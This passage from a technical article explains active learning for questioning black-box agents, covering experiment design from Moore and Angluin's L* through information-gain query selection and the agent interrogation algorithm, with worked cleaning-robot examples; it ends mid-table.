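# Active learning for questioning black-box agents: choosing which starting states and intents to test

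## What it means to learn an agent's behaviour by questioning it

Active learning, applied to an AI agent, is a method for finding out what the agent does and under which conditions. The evaluator chooses each test based on the results so far. The agent may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model with tools. The evaluator does not need access to the agent's code, only a way to place it in a situation, give it a goal and record what happens. The result is a written model of the agent that a user can consult before relying on it. In most AI evaluations, by contrast, the agent attempts a fixed list of tasks and receives a score.

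The term "active learning" comes from machine learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the field's key hypothesis, which is that an algorithm will learn more from less data if it can choose the data. In the survey's toy example, a program had to sort 400 points into two groups. It classified 70% of the remaining points correctly after training on 30 randomly chosen labels, and 90% after training on 30 labels chosen where it was least certain. When evaluators study an agent this way, each label is the outcome of a test run. They use these outcomes to train a model of the agent's behaviour, and the agent itself does not change.

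### The setting

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the setting with a cleaning robot. Whether the robot manages to clean a dirty location depends on its charge, where it stands and whether it holds the vacuum. The robot is a black-box agent, meaning that the evaluator can observe its behaviour but not its internal workings.

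The tests take place in a simulator, software that runs the robot's environment. Bramblett and colleagues need the simulator only to reset to an initial state, return to any state already visited, carry out an action and list the actions available. The situation in which a test run begins, called its starting state, must therefore be the initial state or one already visited. To test the robot with a low battery at the far end of the building, for example, someone must first get it into that state. Developers can grant this kind of access while keeping their software secret, which is why Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, consider it reasonable for assessors or regulators to demand it.

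A raw simulator state is of little use to a reader. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a state made up of coordinates and roll, pitch and yaw angles. An abstraction is a function that turns this state into a list of statements a user understands, such as "the robot is charged", "the robot has the vacuum" and "location 1 is clean". In all three of these works, the evaluator receives a ready-made abstraction. The abstraction limits what the evaluator can learn. If the robot fails on wet floors and no statement describes whether a floor is wet, the failures will look random.

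The short-term objective that the evaluator gives the robot, such as "location 1 is clean", is an intent. (Bramblett and colleagues keep the word "goal" for what the user ultimately wants, towards which an intent may be one step.) What the robot does when given an intent is a capability, and a description of it has a condition and a set of outcomes with probabilities. For the cleaning robot, one rule reads:

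- Intent: location 1 is clean.
- Condition: the robot has the vacuum, and it is either charged or at the charger.
- Outcomes: in 50% of runs location 1 is clean and the robot's battery is flat; in 25% location 1 is clean and the robot is at the charger; in 25% the battery is flat and location 1 is still dirty.

The robot succeeds three times in four. When it starts out charged, it also ends up with a flat battery three times in four. The owner would probably want to know this, but a record of passes and failures would not include it.

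A capability differs from a primitive action. Primitive actions are the basic moves that the environment offers, such as rolling forward or closing a gripper, and their effects depend on the robot's hardware and surroundings. Whether the robot can clean a room depends on how it combines those moves, such as whether it fetches the vacuum, say, or recharges on the way. Two robots with identical hardware can differ in this, and a software update can change it while every primitive action stays the same. Verma and colleagues made the distinction with a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the primitive actions are keystrokes, which are the same for players of any skill, and a capability is something like "defeat the monster Ganon".

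They also tested whether capability descriptions help people. They showed 43 people descriptions of the game agent's six capabilities and 41 others descriptions of its keystrokes, then asked both groups how the agent could get from one pictured state to another. The group that saw the capabilities answered faster on all five questions and got more of them right. However, the two groups chose from different lists of answers, so the gap in accuracy may be partly due to how the options were worded.

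### Queries and what they cost

A query is a single test of the agent. It consists of a starting state, an instruction for the agent to follow from there, and the number of times to repeat the run. The instruction can be a single intent or a policy, which is a rule for choosing which capability to use in each state the agent may reach.

Repeats are needed because the same agent may act differently in the same situation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Although they turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The number of repeats needed depends on how rare an outcome the evaluator cares about. An outcome that has a 25% chance of occurring on each run has about a one in four chance of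 not appearing in five runs. In 25 runs, the number that Bramblett and colleagues used, that chance falls below one in a thousand. But an outcome that occurs on average once in fifty runs still has a 60% chance of not appearing in 25.

Testing is limited by a budget, which can be measured in simulator runs, time or money. Agents built on large language models are expensive to test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under two dollars each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a single software-engineering benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal.

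Testing every situation is therefore feasible only for the smallest problems. Three yes-or-no statements about the robot (it is charged, it has the vacuum, it is at the charger) give eight kinds of starting state, so at 25 runs each the evaluator needs 200 runs per intent. Adding ten more statements, about doors, stairs and cups left on the floor, gives 8,192 kinds of starting state and 204,800 runs per intent. At the leaderboard's average price, testing one intent would then cost more than $370,000.

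### The loop

An active-learning evaluator spends the budget by going round five steps:

1. Keep every description of the agent that fits the data so far. At the outset this is the whole hypothesis space, the set of descriptions that the evaluator considers possible.
2. Find a situation in which the remaining descriptions disagree about what the agent will do.
3. Choose a query there. A query for which two candidate descriptions predict different outcomes is a distinguishing query.
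4. Run it on the agent.
5. Add the results to the data, discard the descriptions that no longer fit, and start again, until the survivors agree or the budget runs out.

Suppose the evaluator has seen one run, in which the robot started charged, holding the vacuum and away from the charger, and cleaned location 1. Suppose also that the robot either always succeeds from a given start or never does, that only charge and having the vacuum can affect the outcome, and that neither can cause failure. Four descriptions fit this run: the robot needs both, only the charge, only the vacuum, or neither. Repeating the run wouldn't help to choose between them, because all four predict success. If the robot instead starts charged with the vacuum in a cupboard, two descriptions predict success and two predict failure. The robot fails, which leaves "both" and "only the vacuum". The evaluator can separate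 these by starting the robot with a low battery and the vacuum in hand. The robot fails again, so it needs both.

The hypothesis "vacuum and charge" is also wrong, or at least incomplete. Every test so far took place away from the charger. If the hypotheses can include location, "vacuum, and either charge or a position at the charger" fits the data equally well. To distinguish the two, we start the robot at the charger with a low battery and the vacuum in hand. This time it cleans the room, as only the second hypothesis predicts.

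Searching a narrow hypothesis space takes fewer runs, but the description that remains may be wrong because the space may not include the correct one. In their 2023 work, Verma and colleagues let each statement be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 27 possible conditions for three statements. The robot's actual condition contains an "or" and none of the 27 does, so no amount of questioning will find it. Bramblett and colleagues allow any combination of "and", "or" and "not", which gives 256 possible conditions, including the robot's. With no restriction on the form of the condition, however, the result from one kind of start implies nothing about the others, so the evaluator must try all eight before a single description remains. The evaluator then saves runs by not repeating tests whose results are already known and by finding a way to reach untried starts.

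Watching the robot in ordinary use cannot replace the questioning loop. If the owner puts it on the charger every night with the vacuum attached, a year of logs may contain only one kind of starting state and one kind of result. Those logs would be consistent with all the descriptions above. According to Verma and colleagues, methods that learn from passive records can arrive at incorrect models because they do not intervene.

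### A score and a conditional description

The usual alternative is a fixed task suite, a list of tasks settled before testing begins and run in full on every agent. Imagine two robots and a suite of ten cleaning tasks:

| Starting state | Tasks | Robot A succeeds | Robot B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, vacuum in hand | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low battery away from the charger, vacuum in hand | 3 | 0 | 3 |
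| Charged, vacuum in another room | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **70%** | **70%** |

Robot A never recharges, and Robot B never fetches the vacuum. An owner who leaves the vacuum lying about should buy Robot A, and one who forgets to charge things should buy Robot B. Yet both robots get the same score, as would a robot that failed at random three times in ten wherever it started. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy figures, which don't distinguish predictable failure from random failure at the same rate. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

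Part of this is a reporting problem, which can be fixed by publishing the rows of the table along with the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for this as a general norm and offers a repository of more than 10.7 million individual responses to show that it is feasible. Readers could then see how A and B differ, but they would still have no result for a robot that starts with both a low battery and the vacuum in another room, because none of the ten tasks begins that way. Burnell and colleagues make the general point that a benchmark has to cover the space of problems before it can show how performance varies across that space.

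In the active-learning loop, the evaluator fixes the simulator, the vocabulary and the budget in advance, but not the tests. The descriptions that still fit the agent's answers disagree about the combination missing from the suite, so it becomes a candidate for the next query even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The loop can test it only if the vocabulary includes charge and vacuum and the budget lasts long enough.

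Fixed suites make agents easier to compare, because both robots face the same ten tasks and their scores can be set side by side. In the loop, each robot gets its own queries, and a raw success rate means very little because an evaluator who has just found a weak spot may spend half the budget there. The evaluator has to compare what the two finished descriptions predict for the same starting state and intent. Direct comparison is still possible when tests are chosen along the way. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) lets an algorithm choose a task and two agents in every round and scores both agents on that task. The output is a ranking, though, and a buyer who had one for these robots still would not know about the vacuum in the other room.

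### How wrong is the learned model?

A description that predicts probabilities can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, and researchers need a number for this. The usual one is variational distance, the average gap between the transition probabilities that the learned model predicts and those the agent shows:

$$VD(M, M^*) = \frac{1}{|D^*|}\sum_{(s,c,s')\in D^*}\left|\,P_M(s'\mid s,c)-P_{M^*}(s'\mid s,c)\,\right|$$

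Here *M* is the learned model and *M\** the true one. A transition (*s*, *c*, *s′*) means that the agent started in state *s*, used capability *c* and ended in state *s′*. *D\** is the set of all transitions the agent can produce. A value of zero means a perfect match.

If we merge the cleaning robot's three outcomes into two, it cleans location 1 with probability 0.75 and fails with probability 0.25. Suppose the learned model predicts 0.90 and 0.10 after a lucky series of runs. The gaps are |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15 and |0.10 − 0.25| = 0.15, so the average gap is 0.15.

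With two outcomes, the variational distance equals the total variation distance, a standard statistical measure that takes half the sum of the gaps. With more outcomes, the two differ. Suppose the model predicts 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 for the robot's three original outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The gaps add up to 0.40, so the total variation distance is 0.20, but the variational distance divides by three and comes to 0.13. Agents with many possible outcomes therefore tend to get lower values, which makes it hard to compare values from different environments.

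Nobody can look up the true probabilities of a black box, so in practice the number is an estimate. Bramblett and colleagues run the agent and the learned model through the same fresh set of capability sequences and compare how often each transition occurs. They average over every transition that either one produces, so an outcome that the model predicts but the agent never produces also counts as an error.

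The average gives every transition the same weight, whatever its consequences. If the robot knocks a lamp off a table in 1% of runs and the learned model leaves out that outcome, the omission counts as a gap of 0.01, the same as predicting a probability of 0.76 when the true probability is 0.75.

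## Experiments on unknown machines and the theory of choosing questions, from 1956

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied how to find out what a sealed machine does. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to its next state, and the experimenter sees only an output that depends on the current state. An experiment is a series of inputs, and the experimenter may choose each one based on the outputs so far.

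Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing beforehand, because some other machine would have given the same outputs so far and would behave differently later. A robot that has cleaned a room 1,000 times may contain a counter that stops it on the 1,001st. The experimenter therefore has to assume something that limits the possible machines, and Moore assumed a maximum number of states. With that limit, a long enough experiment will identify any machine in which every state can be reached from every other. Telling two states apart takes fewer inputs than identifying the whole machine. If two states of a machine with *n* states differ in behaviour at all, some series of at most *n* − 1 inputs will show the difference.

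Identifying the whole machine can take far longer, as in Moore's example of a combination lock. Suppose a lock has ten keys and a six-key code, and any wrong key sends it back to the start. It has only seven states, but there are a million possible codes, and a failed attempt gives no hint about the right one.

Moore also distinguished a simple experiment, on a single machine, from a multiple experiment, on several identical copies that begin in the same state. For some machines, no simple experiment can reveal the starting state, even though every two states behave differently. The input that would separate state A from state B may send A and C to the same state, and no later input can then distinguish A from C. With several copies, the experimenter can try a different input on each. An evaluator who can reset a simulator has, in effect, as many copies as the budget allows.

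### Learning a machine with L\*

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) introduced L\*, an algorithm that learns such machines efficiently by using a second kind of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a series of inputs and finds out whether the final output is yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine. The "teacher", Angluin's word for whatever answers the queries, either confirms the model or returns a counterexample, a series of inputs for which the model predicts the wrong output.

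A simple example is a robot with two commands, "clean" and "dock". Its battery lasts for two rooms, docking recharges it fully, and a light shows green unless the battery is flat. This machine has three states (two rooms' worth of charge, one, and none), but the light has only two colours. The evaluator knows none of this and can only reset the robot, enter commands and look at the light.

The evaluator starts with the shortest experiments. The light is green before any command, after a single "clean" and after a single "dock". The simplest model that fits has one state, where the light is always green. The evaluator submits this model, and the teacher returns the counterexample "clean, clean", after which the light is red.

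L\* keeps the results in an observation table. Each row stands for a series of commands already entered, and each column for what happens if certain further commands follow. The evaluator now adds rows for "clean" and "clean, clean", and for every way of extending them by one command. At this stage the table has one column, the colour of the light now, and a problem appears in it. The rows for "no commands" and "clean" look identical, since both show green. Yet one more "clean" gives green in the first case and red in the second, so the two cannot be the same state. The remedy is a new column for the light after one more "clean":

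| Commands so far | Light now | Light after one more "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| none | green | green |
| clean | green | red |
| clean, clean | red | red |
| dock | green | green |
| clean, dock | green | green |
| clean, clean, clean | red | red |
| clean, clean, dock | green | green |

The top three rows all differ, so the robot has at least three states. Each of the other four rows matches one of the top three, and these matches give the transitions. "Dock" always leads back to the first state, and cleaning with a flat battery changes nothing. *L\* Algorithm*, a write-up adapted from Angluin's paper, requires the table to be closed and consistent before the evaluator submits a model. A table is closed if every one-step extension matches a row that already stands for a state, and consistent if matching rows still match after any further command. This table is both, so the evaluator submits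 the three-state model, and the teacher confirms it. By then the evaluator has used eleven different command series and two equivalence queries.

The evaluator never saw the battery and could tell a full one from a half-full one only by what the robot did later. L\* finds other hidden states the same way. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the model, so a machine with *n* states can produce at most *n* − 1 counterexamples. The total work grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. Learning from a fixed record is much harder. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a given set of observations is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

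The speed depends on the teacher. With a combination lock, the evaluator's first model would be a box that never opens, and a perfect teacher would reply with the code. Nobody can buy such a teacher for a real agent. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared equivalence queries with random sampling, which an evaluator can actually carry out. For the *i*-th model, the evaluator runs

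$$q_i=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

random tests and accepts the model if none contradicts it. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, an accepted model is wrong on no more than a fraction *ε* of tests drawn in the same way. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the first model needs 369 tests and the second 439. But the guarantee covers only the kind of test that the evaluator draws. Six random keys open the lock one time in a million, so "it never opens" would almost certainly survive all 369 tests, and it would satisfy the guarantee too.

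### Machines without a reset

L\* requires every series of inputs to begin from the same state. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1993) removed that requirement by using homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of inputs whose outputs determine the machine's final state, whatever state it started in.

Suppose a robot goes round a ring of three rooms, only one of which has a charger, and it can report only whether it sees the charger. No series of moves will bring it to the same room from every starting room, but the evaluator can tell where it is from its answers after two moves. "No, no" means that it is just before the charger room, "no, yes" means that it is in the charger room, and "yes, no" means that it has just left the charger room. Each pair of answers always identifies the same room, so seeing a pair again serves as a reset.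 The evaluator can keep a separate L\* table for each pair and add to the one for the latest pair.

The evaluator doesn't know a homing sequence at the start either, so Rivest and Schapire infer one during the experiment. If the sequence is a single move, the answer "no" fits two different rooms. The evaluator eventually sees different behaviour after the same "no", concludes that one move is too short and lengthens the sequence. This works only if the machine can always get back to where it was, so it would fail with a robot that fell down the stairs and broke.

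Rivest and Schapire also reduced the work needed to process a counterexample. In the original algorithm, every initial part of a counterexample becomes a new row, so a counterexample 1,000 inputs long may add 1,000 rows. Rivest and Schapire instead use binary search to find the one point where the model goes wrong, which takes about ten queries. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes the number of queries as logarithmic in the length of the longest counterexample.

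A later paper, *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, gives a learner that does without the equivalence queries as well. The learner takes a long random walk through the machine and uses it to decide which further walks to make. If the first walk has passed through every state, the final model is exactly right. The method suits machines in which random inputs soon reach every state, so it does not suit combination locks.

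### Machines that vary from run to run

A membership query has no single answer if the machine can respond differently to the same inputs. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) adapted L\* to this case in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*. One of their examples is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, delivers coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise resets and keeps the money. They first developed a version for an ideal teacher who knows every probability exactly, then one that requires only resetting the machine, entering inputs and observing outputs.

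In the practical version, each cell of the table holds counts, such as 80 coffees and 20 resets. Two rows no longer have to match exactly. They count as different if some output has appeared in one and never in the other, or if the observed frequencies of an output are too far apart:

$$\left|\hat p_1-\hat p_2\right|>\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}$$

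Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of observations, and *α* sets how cautious the test is. Tappler and colleagues used *α* = 0.05. With 100 observations of each, the gap must exceed 0.27, so the test would not distinguish a machine that delivers coffee 80% of the time from one that delivers it 60% of the time. Separating those two frequencies takes 185 observations of each.

Some of the sampled tests that replace the teacher repeat rarely seen situations to make the counts more reliable. The others are used to find counterexamples. Each aims to reach a randomly chosen state of the current model, with some random inputs on the way, and checks whether anything happens that should be impossible under the model. Where there are too few data to estimate a transition, it leads to a special state labelled "chaos", so that a reader can tell an untested case from a tested one. Tappler and colleagues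 proved that the model converges to the correct one as the number of samples grows without limit.

They compared the method with IoAlergia, a passive algorithm, using about the same amount of data from randomly chosen inputs. In a small grid world where a robot sometimes slips sideways, the active method found all 35 states and IoAlergia found 21. The true probability of reaching the goal within 11 steps, with the best choice of moves, was 0.962. The active method's model gave 0.965 and IoAlergia's gave 0.231. The active method did less well on a protocol in which two processes toss coins until they agree. It found 163 of 272 states, and its model gave one way of ending in disagreement a probability of zero, when the true figure was 0.107. The runs had seldom or never reached the relevant states.

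The grid world took 391,530 runs. A laptop can easily simulate that many, but at the average price per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they would cost more than $700,000. Many of the runs go toward discovering the states from scratch. Verma and colleagues, who question planning agents, avoid this by starting with a vocabulary that describes the states.

Random inputs eventually try everything, but an operator's logs may not. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) work out when no quantity of logs can distinguish two models. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. Lateness carries over into the next period in one model but not in the other. The planner's records can never favour either model, because no shipment goes out on that route just after a late one. In general, if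 two models give the same probability to everything the operator's policy can produce, the odds between them never change, however long the records. Murjani and Patel also constructed a maze in which the policy visits every state and the odds still never change, because telling models apart can also depend on which actions are taken in those states.

Their algorithm finds the missing experiment by following both models through the same actions and observations and looking for the nearest point at which they predict different results for some action. In the freight case, that experiment is a single shipment on the route just after a late delivery. The search takes only 4.65 seconds to confirm that two models agree across about a million pairs of states. However, the evaluator must already have written down both models, and with thousands of candidates there are too many pairs to treat each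 one as a separate problem.

### How much a query is worth

A way to compare queries when many candidates remain also dates from 1956. The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. For a query *x* with an unknown result *y*, the expected information gain is

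$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(\theta\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta\mid D,x,y)\big]$$

where *θ* is the true description of the agent, *D* is the data so far and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If 1,000 descriptions are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that the evaluator expects to have after the query from the uncertainty before it. A query to which all the remaining descriptions predict the same result has a gain of zero, as every one of the freight planner's shipments does.

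If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the best yes-or-no query splits the remaining probability in half. It gives exactly one bit of information and, if the descriptions are equally likely, rules out half of them whatever the result. A query gives less information when the agent's behavior varies between runs. Suppose the robot never cleans from a certain start according to half the descriptions, and cleans three times in four according to the other half. One run from that start gives 0.55 bits on average, because the robot could fail to clean in either case.

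Variation can also mislead an evaluator who tests wherever the result is hardest to predict. If the robot turns left or right at random in some corridor, and every description includes this, its next turn is as unpredictable as possible, but the evaluator learns nothing from watching it. The formula gives this test an expected gain of zero, because expected gain is the total uncertainty about the result minus the part that would remain even if the evaluator knew the true description.

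Calculating the gain exactly means going through every description, which is impossible when there are too many to list. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed an alternative in which the evaluator draws a few descriptions at random from those that fit the data and tests where they disagree most. The paper analysed two toy problems, including the high-low game of guessing a number from answers of "higher" or "lower". Randomly chosen examples gave less and less information and the error fell slowly, whereas with the committee the information per query levelled off above zero and the error fell exponentially with the number of queries.

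### When choosing helps and when it cannot

Finding a robot's charge threshold is like playing a high-low guessing game. Suppose charge runs from 1 to 1,000 and the robot cleans location 1 only at or above an unknown level. The evaluator tests it at 500. If it cleans, the threshold is 500 or lower, and if it doesn't, the threshold is higher. Either way, 500 candidates remain. Splitting the remaining range in half each time leaves 250, then 125, and the tenth test leaves one. An evaluator who tested the levels in random order would have to test both the threshold and the level just below it, which takes 667 tests on average.

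A committee would do nearly as well as exact halving. If it draws the thresholds 300 and 700, they disagree about every charge from 300 to 699, and a test anywhere in the middle of that range rules out many of the remaining thresholds. The method also tolerates some randomness in the robot. If the robot succeeds only three times in four above the threshold and never below it, the evaluator can repeat each test until the robot succeeds once or has failed five times. The ten tests then take at most 50 runs and give a wrong threshold less than 1% of the time.

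Suppose instead that the robot cleans from every one of 1,000 starting states except one, and nothing indicates which. Each test in which the robot cleans rules out only one state. In the worst case the evaluator needs 999 tests, after which only the last state can be the bad one, and the average is about 500. The order of the tests makes no difference, so choosing them cleverly is no better than choosing them at random. The evaluator is already 99.9% sure of the first result, so the first test gives only 0.011 bits of information, compared with one bit in the threshold problem.

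Sanjoy Dasgupta explained the difference between such cases in *Coarse Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Learning* (2005). He asked what share of the pairs of hypotheses that still disagree a single query is sure to break up, whatever the answer. If there is always a query that breaks up a fixed share, such as half, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required, while the number of random examples grows in proportion to it. Thresholds behave this way. In the bad-state case, among the pairs that set "nothing is wrong" against "state 1 is bad", "state 2 is bad" and so on, a successful test breaks up one pair in a thousand, and no better query exists.

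Many faults fall between these extremes. Suppose the robot fails across a band of exactly 100 neighbouring charge levels. Tests at 100, 200, 300 and so on must hit the band within ten tries, and halving finds its edge in seven more. Finding the first failure takes about as many tests as it would with random testing, but choosing tests reduces the number needed after that. Dasgupta's bounds allow for this, since they depend on which hypothesis is true as well as on the whole set of hypotheses. A vocabulary in which similar states behave alike therefore helps an evaluator a great deal, because it turns scattered failures into bands.

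The kinds of question the evaluator can ask also matter. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin studied several other kinds, including the disjointness query, which asks whether two sets have anything in common. An evaluator who could ask "is the bad state among these 500?" would find it in ten questions. With membership and equivalence queries alone, Angluin's lower bound for this kind of problem is 999. A simulator run normally tests one starting state, so the evaluator faces the harder version of the problem unless a single run can pass through many states.

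An evaluator who only needs a model that is right for 99% of starting states can skip all 999 tests and predict that the robot always cleans, which is right for 99.9% of them. But if the robot drives into the stairwell in the one bad state, the evaluator needs to find that state. Without some clue about where to look, active learning can't find it with far fewer tests.

### Steps that teach nothing by themselves

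An evaluator who always takes the query with the highest expected gain is planning only one step ahead, but this often works well. Dasgupta showed in *Analysis of a Greedy Active Learning Strategy* (2004) that repeatedly splitting the remaining probability as evenly as possible needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/*p*) times as many queries as the best possible plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 28. This upper limit is loose, and on the charge threshold the one-step rule is the best plan. Dasgupta's result assumes that every query is available from the start.

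That assumption often fails for an agent in a simulator, because the evaluator must first get the agent into any new starting state. The steps to get there may all have predictable results, so each has an expected gain of zero. An evaluator who ranks queries by immediate gain will prefer any closer test with even a small expected gain, and may never reach the new state.

Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, proved how bad this can get. A "capability" is an instrument, a data source or anything else that an investigator must acquire before making some measurement. In their construction, the investigator wants to answer a yes-or-no question. A weak test is always available and costs 1. A perfect test also costs 1, but the investigator must first build a chain of tools, and building them reveals nothing about the answer.

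Suppose the weak test is right 51% of the time and there are two tools to build, each taking 3 units of effort. Building both and running the perfect test takes 7 units. Reaching 95% confidence with the weak test alone takes about 3,300 repetitions. A one-step planner always chooses the weak test, because it is worth slightly more than zero bits and a build is worth zero. As the weak test gets closer to a coin toss, the ratio between the effort the two approaches require grows without limit. Looking further ahead helps only if the chain of tools is short enough. For any fixed number of steps, Hassoon and Dredze can make the chain one tool longer, so that the first build again appears to give no information.

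Hassoon and Dredze confirmed this on simulated circuits with a hidden part that the investigator could measure properly only after building two tools. With a budget of 30, the one-step rule never built a tool and reached the required confidence in none of 100 circuits. Their planner, CG-Plan, succeeded in all 100 and used an average of 9.2 of the budget. It estimates how much of the budget it would use to build the missing tools and run the tests that follow, compares this with measuring directly, and chooses the option that uses less. The one-step rule failed only where direct measurement was poor, and its success rate rose to 100% as they let the ordinary outputs reveal more about the hidden part.

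Other ways round the problem took more computation or were unreliable. With only 11 actions to choose from, examining every possible sequence of steps meant looking at 135 positions for two steps ahead, 1,571 for three and 18,661 for four. Picking an action at random one time in ten sometimes led to a tool, but often a useless one, and this strategy failed in every run when the direct route was almost closed. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all, succeeded, but it needed 300 simulated futures per decision for a chain of two tools and 3,000 for a chain of five. Bramblett and colleagues also use tree search over sequences of queries.

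Hassoon and Dredze built these circuits to expose the weakness, and they leave open how often real investigations contain such long chains. Both CG-Plan and the tree search also had a map of which tools unlock which measurements. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar agent starts without one, and the runs used to learn which states lead to which others count against the same budget.

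## Questioning planning agents, 2019 to 2023

An evaluator can use a partial description of an agent to plan further tests. If the description already includes what driving and loading do, for example, the evaluator can use it to plan how to reach the state where the next test should happen. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Arizona State University built four systems that use partial descriptions to work out what to ask next. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) presents them as versions of one assessment module, a program that questions an agent in a simulator and returns a description in the user's own vocabulary.

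The earliest system is the agent interrogation algorithm. It assumes that the evaluator knows the names of the agent's actions, that the agent does not change, and that an action taken in the same state always has the same result. Each of the three later systems drops only one of these assumptions.

### Preconditions and effects

All four systems describe actions in a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. A precondition lists what must be true or false for an action to work, and an effect lists what the action changes. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, give the example of a delivery agent that loads packages into trucks:

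- Action: load a package into a truck at a location.
- Precondition: the truck is at the location, and the package is at the location.
- Effect: the package is in the truck and no longer at the location.

Anything the effect leaves out stays as it was, so the truck is still at the location afterwards. The description holds for any package, truck and location, so the evaluator doesn't have to learn loading again for each new package.

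An action's precondition can require a statement such as "the package is at the location" to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. The action's effect can make the statement true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Each pair of a statement and an action therefore has nine possible forms. An agent with four actions and a vocabulary of five statements has 20 such pairs, which allow 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, different models. Verma and colleagues leave out two of the nine forms as redundant, since an action that requires a statement to be true cannot then make it true. This leaves 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, models.

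### The agent interrogation algorithm

A query in this system is a starting state and a list of actions. For example, the truck and a package are at the depot, and the agent must load the package, drive to the shop and unload. The agent tries this in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. The agent does not need to know the user's vocabulary or explain itself.

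The algorithm starts with an empty model and fills in one slot at a time, without ever listing all the models. A slot is the place for one statement in the precondition or the effect of one action, so twenty pairs of a statement and an action have 40 slots. Filling the first slot in its three possible ways gives three partial models. Each stands for all the complete models that fill that slot the same way, about four billion billion of them. If the agent's answer contradicts a partial model, the algorithm discards all of those complete models at once. It then moves on to the next slot with the partial models that remain. The work therefore grows with the number of slots, although the number of complete models triples with each added slot.

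For the pair "load" and "the package is at the location", the algorithm might already have a starting state in which loading works, with the truck and the package both at the depot. In the first run, the agent loads the package, which is then no longer at the depot. The second run starts from the same state except that the package is at the shop, and the agent fails to load it.

| Before loading, "the package is at the location" | It becomes true | It becomes false | It stays the same |
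|---|---|---|---|
| must be true | excluded by run 1 | **fits both runs** | excluded by run 1 |
| must be false | excluded by run 1 | excluded by run 1 | excluded by run 1 |
| makes no difference | excluded by run 1 | excluded by run 2 | excluded by run 1 |

The first run leaves two of the nine forms and the second leaves one. The actual algorithm treats the precondition and the effect as separate slots and compares the three versions of each slot in pairs, so it may generate more than two queries. But it stores every answer, so it doesn't run the agent again if a query repeats.

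The second run is informative only because the rest of the starting state is known to work. Early in the process, this is often not yet known. The algorithm might test whether loading puts the package in the truck before it has established where the package has to be. If it starts the agent with the truck at the depot and the package elsewhere, loading fails, and both versions of the effect remain possible. The algorithm then searches a stock of other states for one in which the action works. It changes the statements that differ between the two states, one at a time, to find which ones matter. In the experiments, Verma and colleagues collected at most 60 such states per problem by letting the agent act at random.

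The algorithm uses an ordinary planning program to find a query that separates two partial models. The planner keeps a copy of the world for each model, applies the same actions to both, and searches for a point where the copies differ or where only one model allows the next action. Suppose one model omits the fact that a loaded package leaves the depot. Under that model, the agent could load the same package twice in a row, so "load, load" is a distinguishing query. The real agent stops after the first load. Verma and colleagues proved that this planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists from the given starting state.

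They also proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that every model it returns behaves just as the agent does. The proof assumes that the user's vocabulary and the notation can express the agent's behaviour, so it would not cover the cleaning robot from the first section, whose condition contains an "or".

For the main experiments, Verma and colleagues took ten problems from the International Planning Competition. They gave each agent the correct action descriptions and hid these from the algorithm, which recovered them. Five of the ten show the range:

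| Problem | What the agent does | Actions | Statements | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
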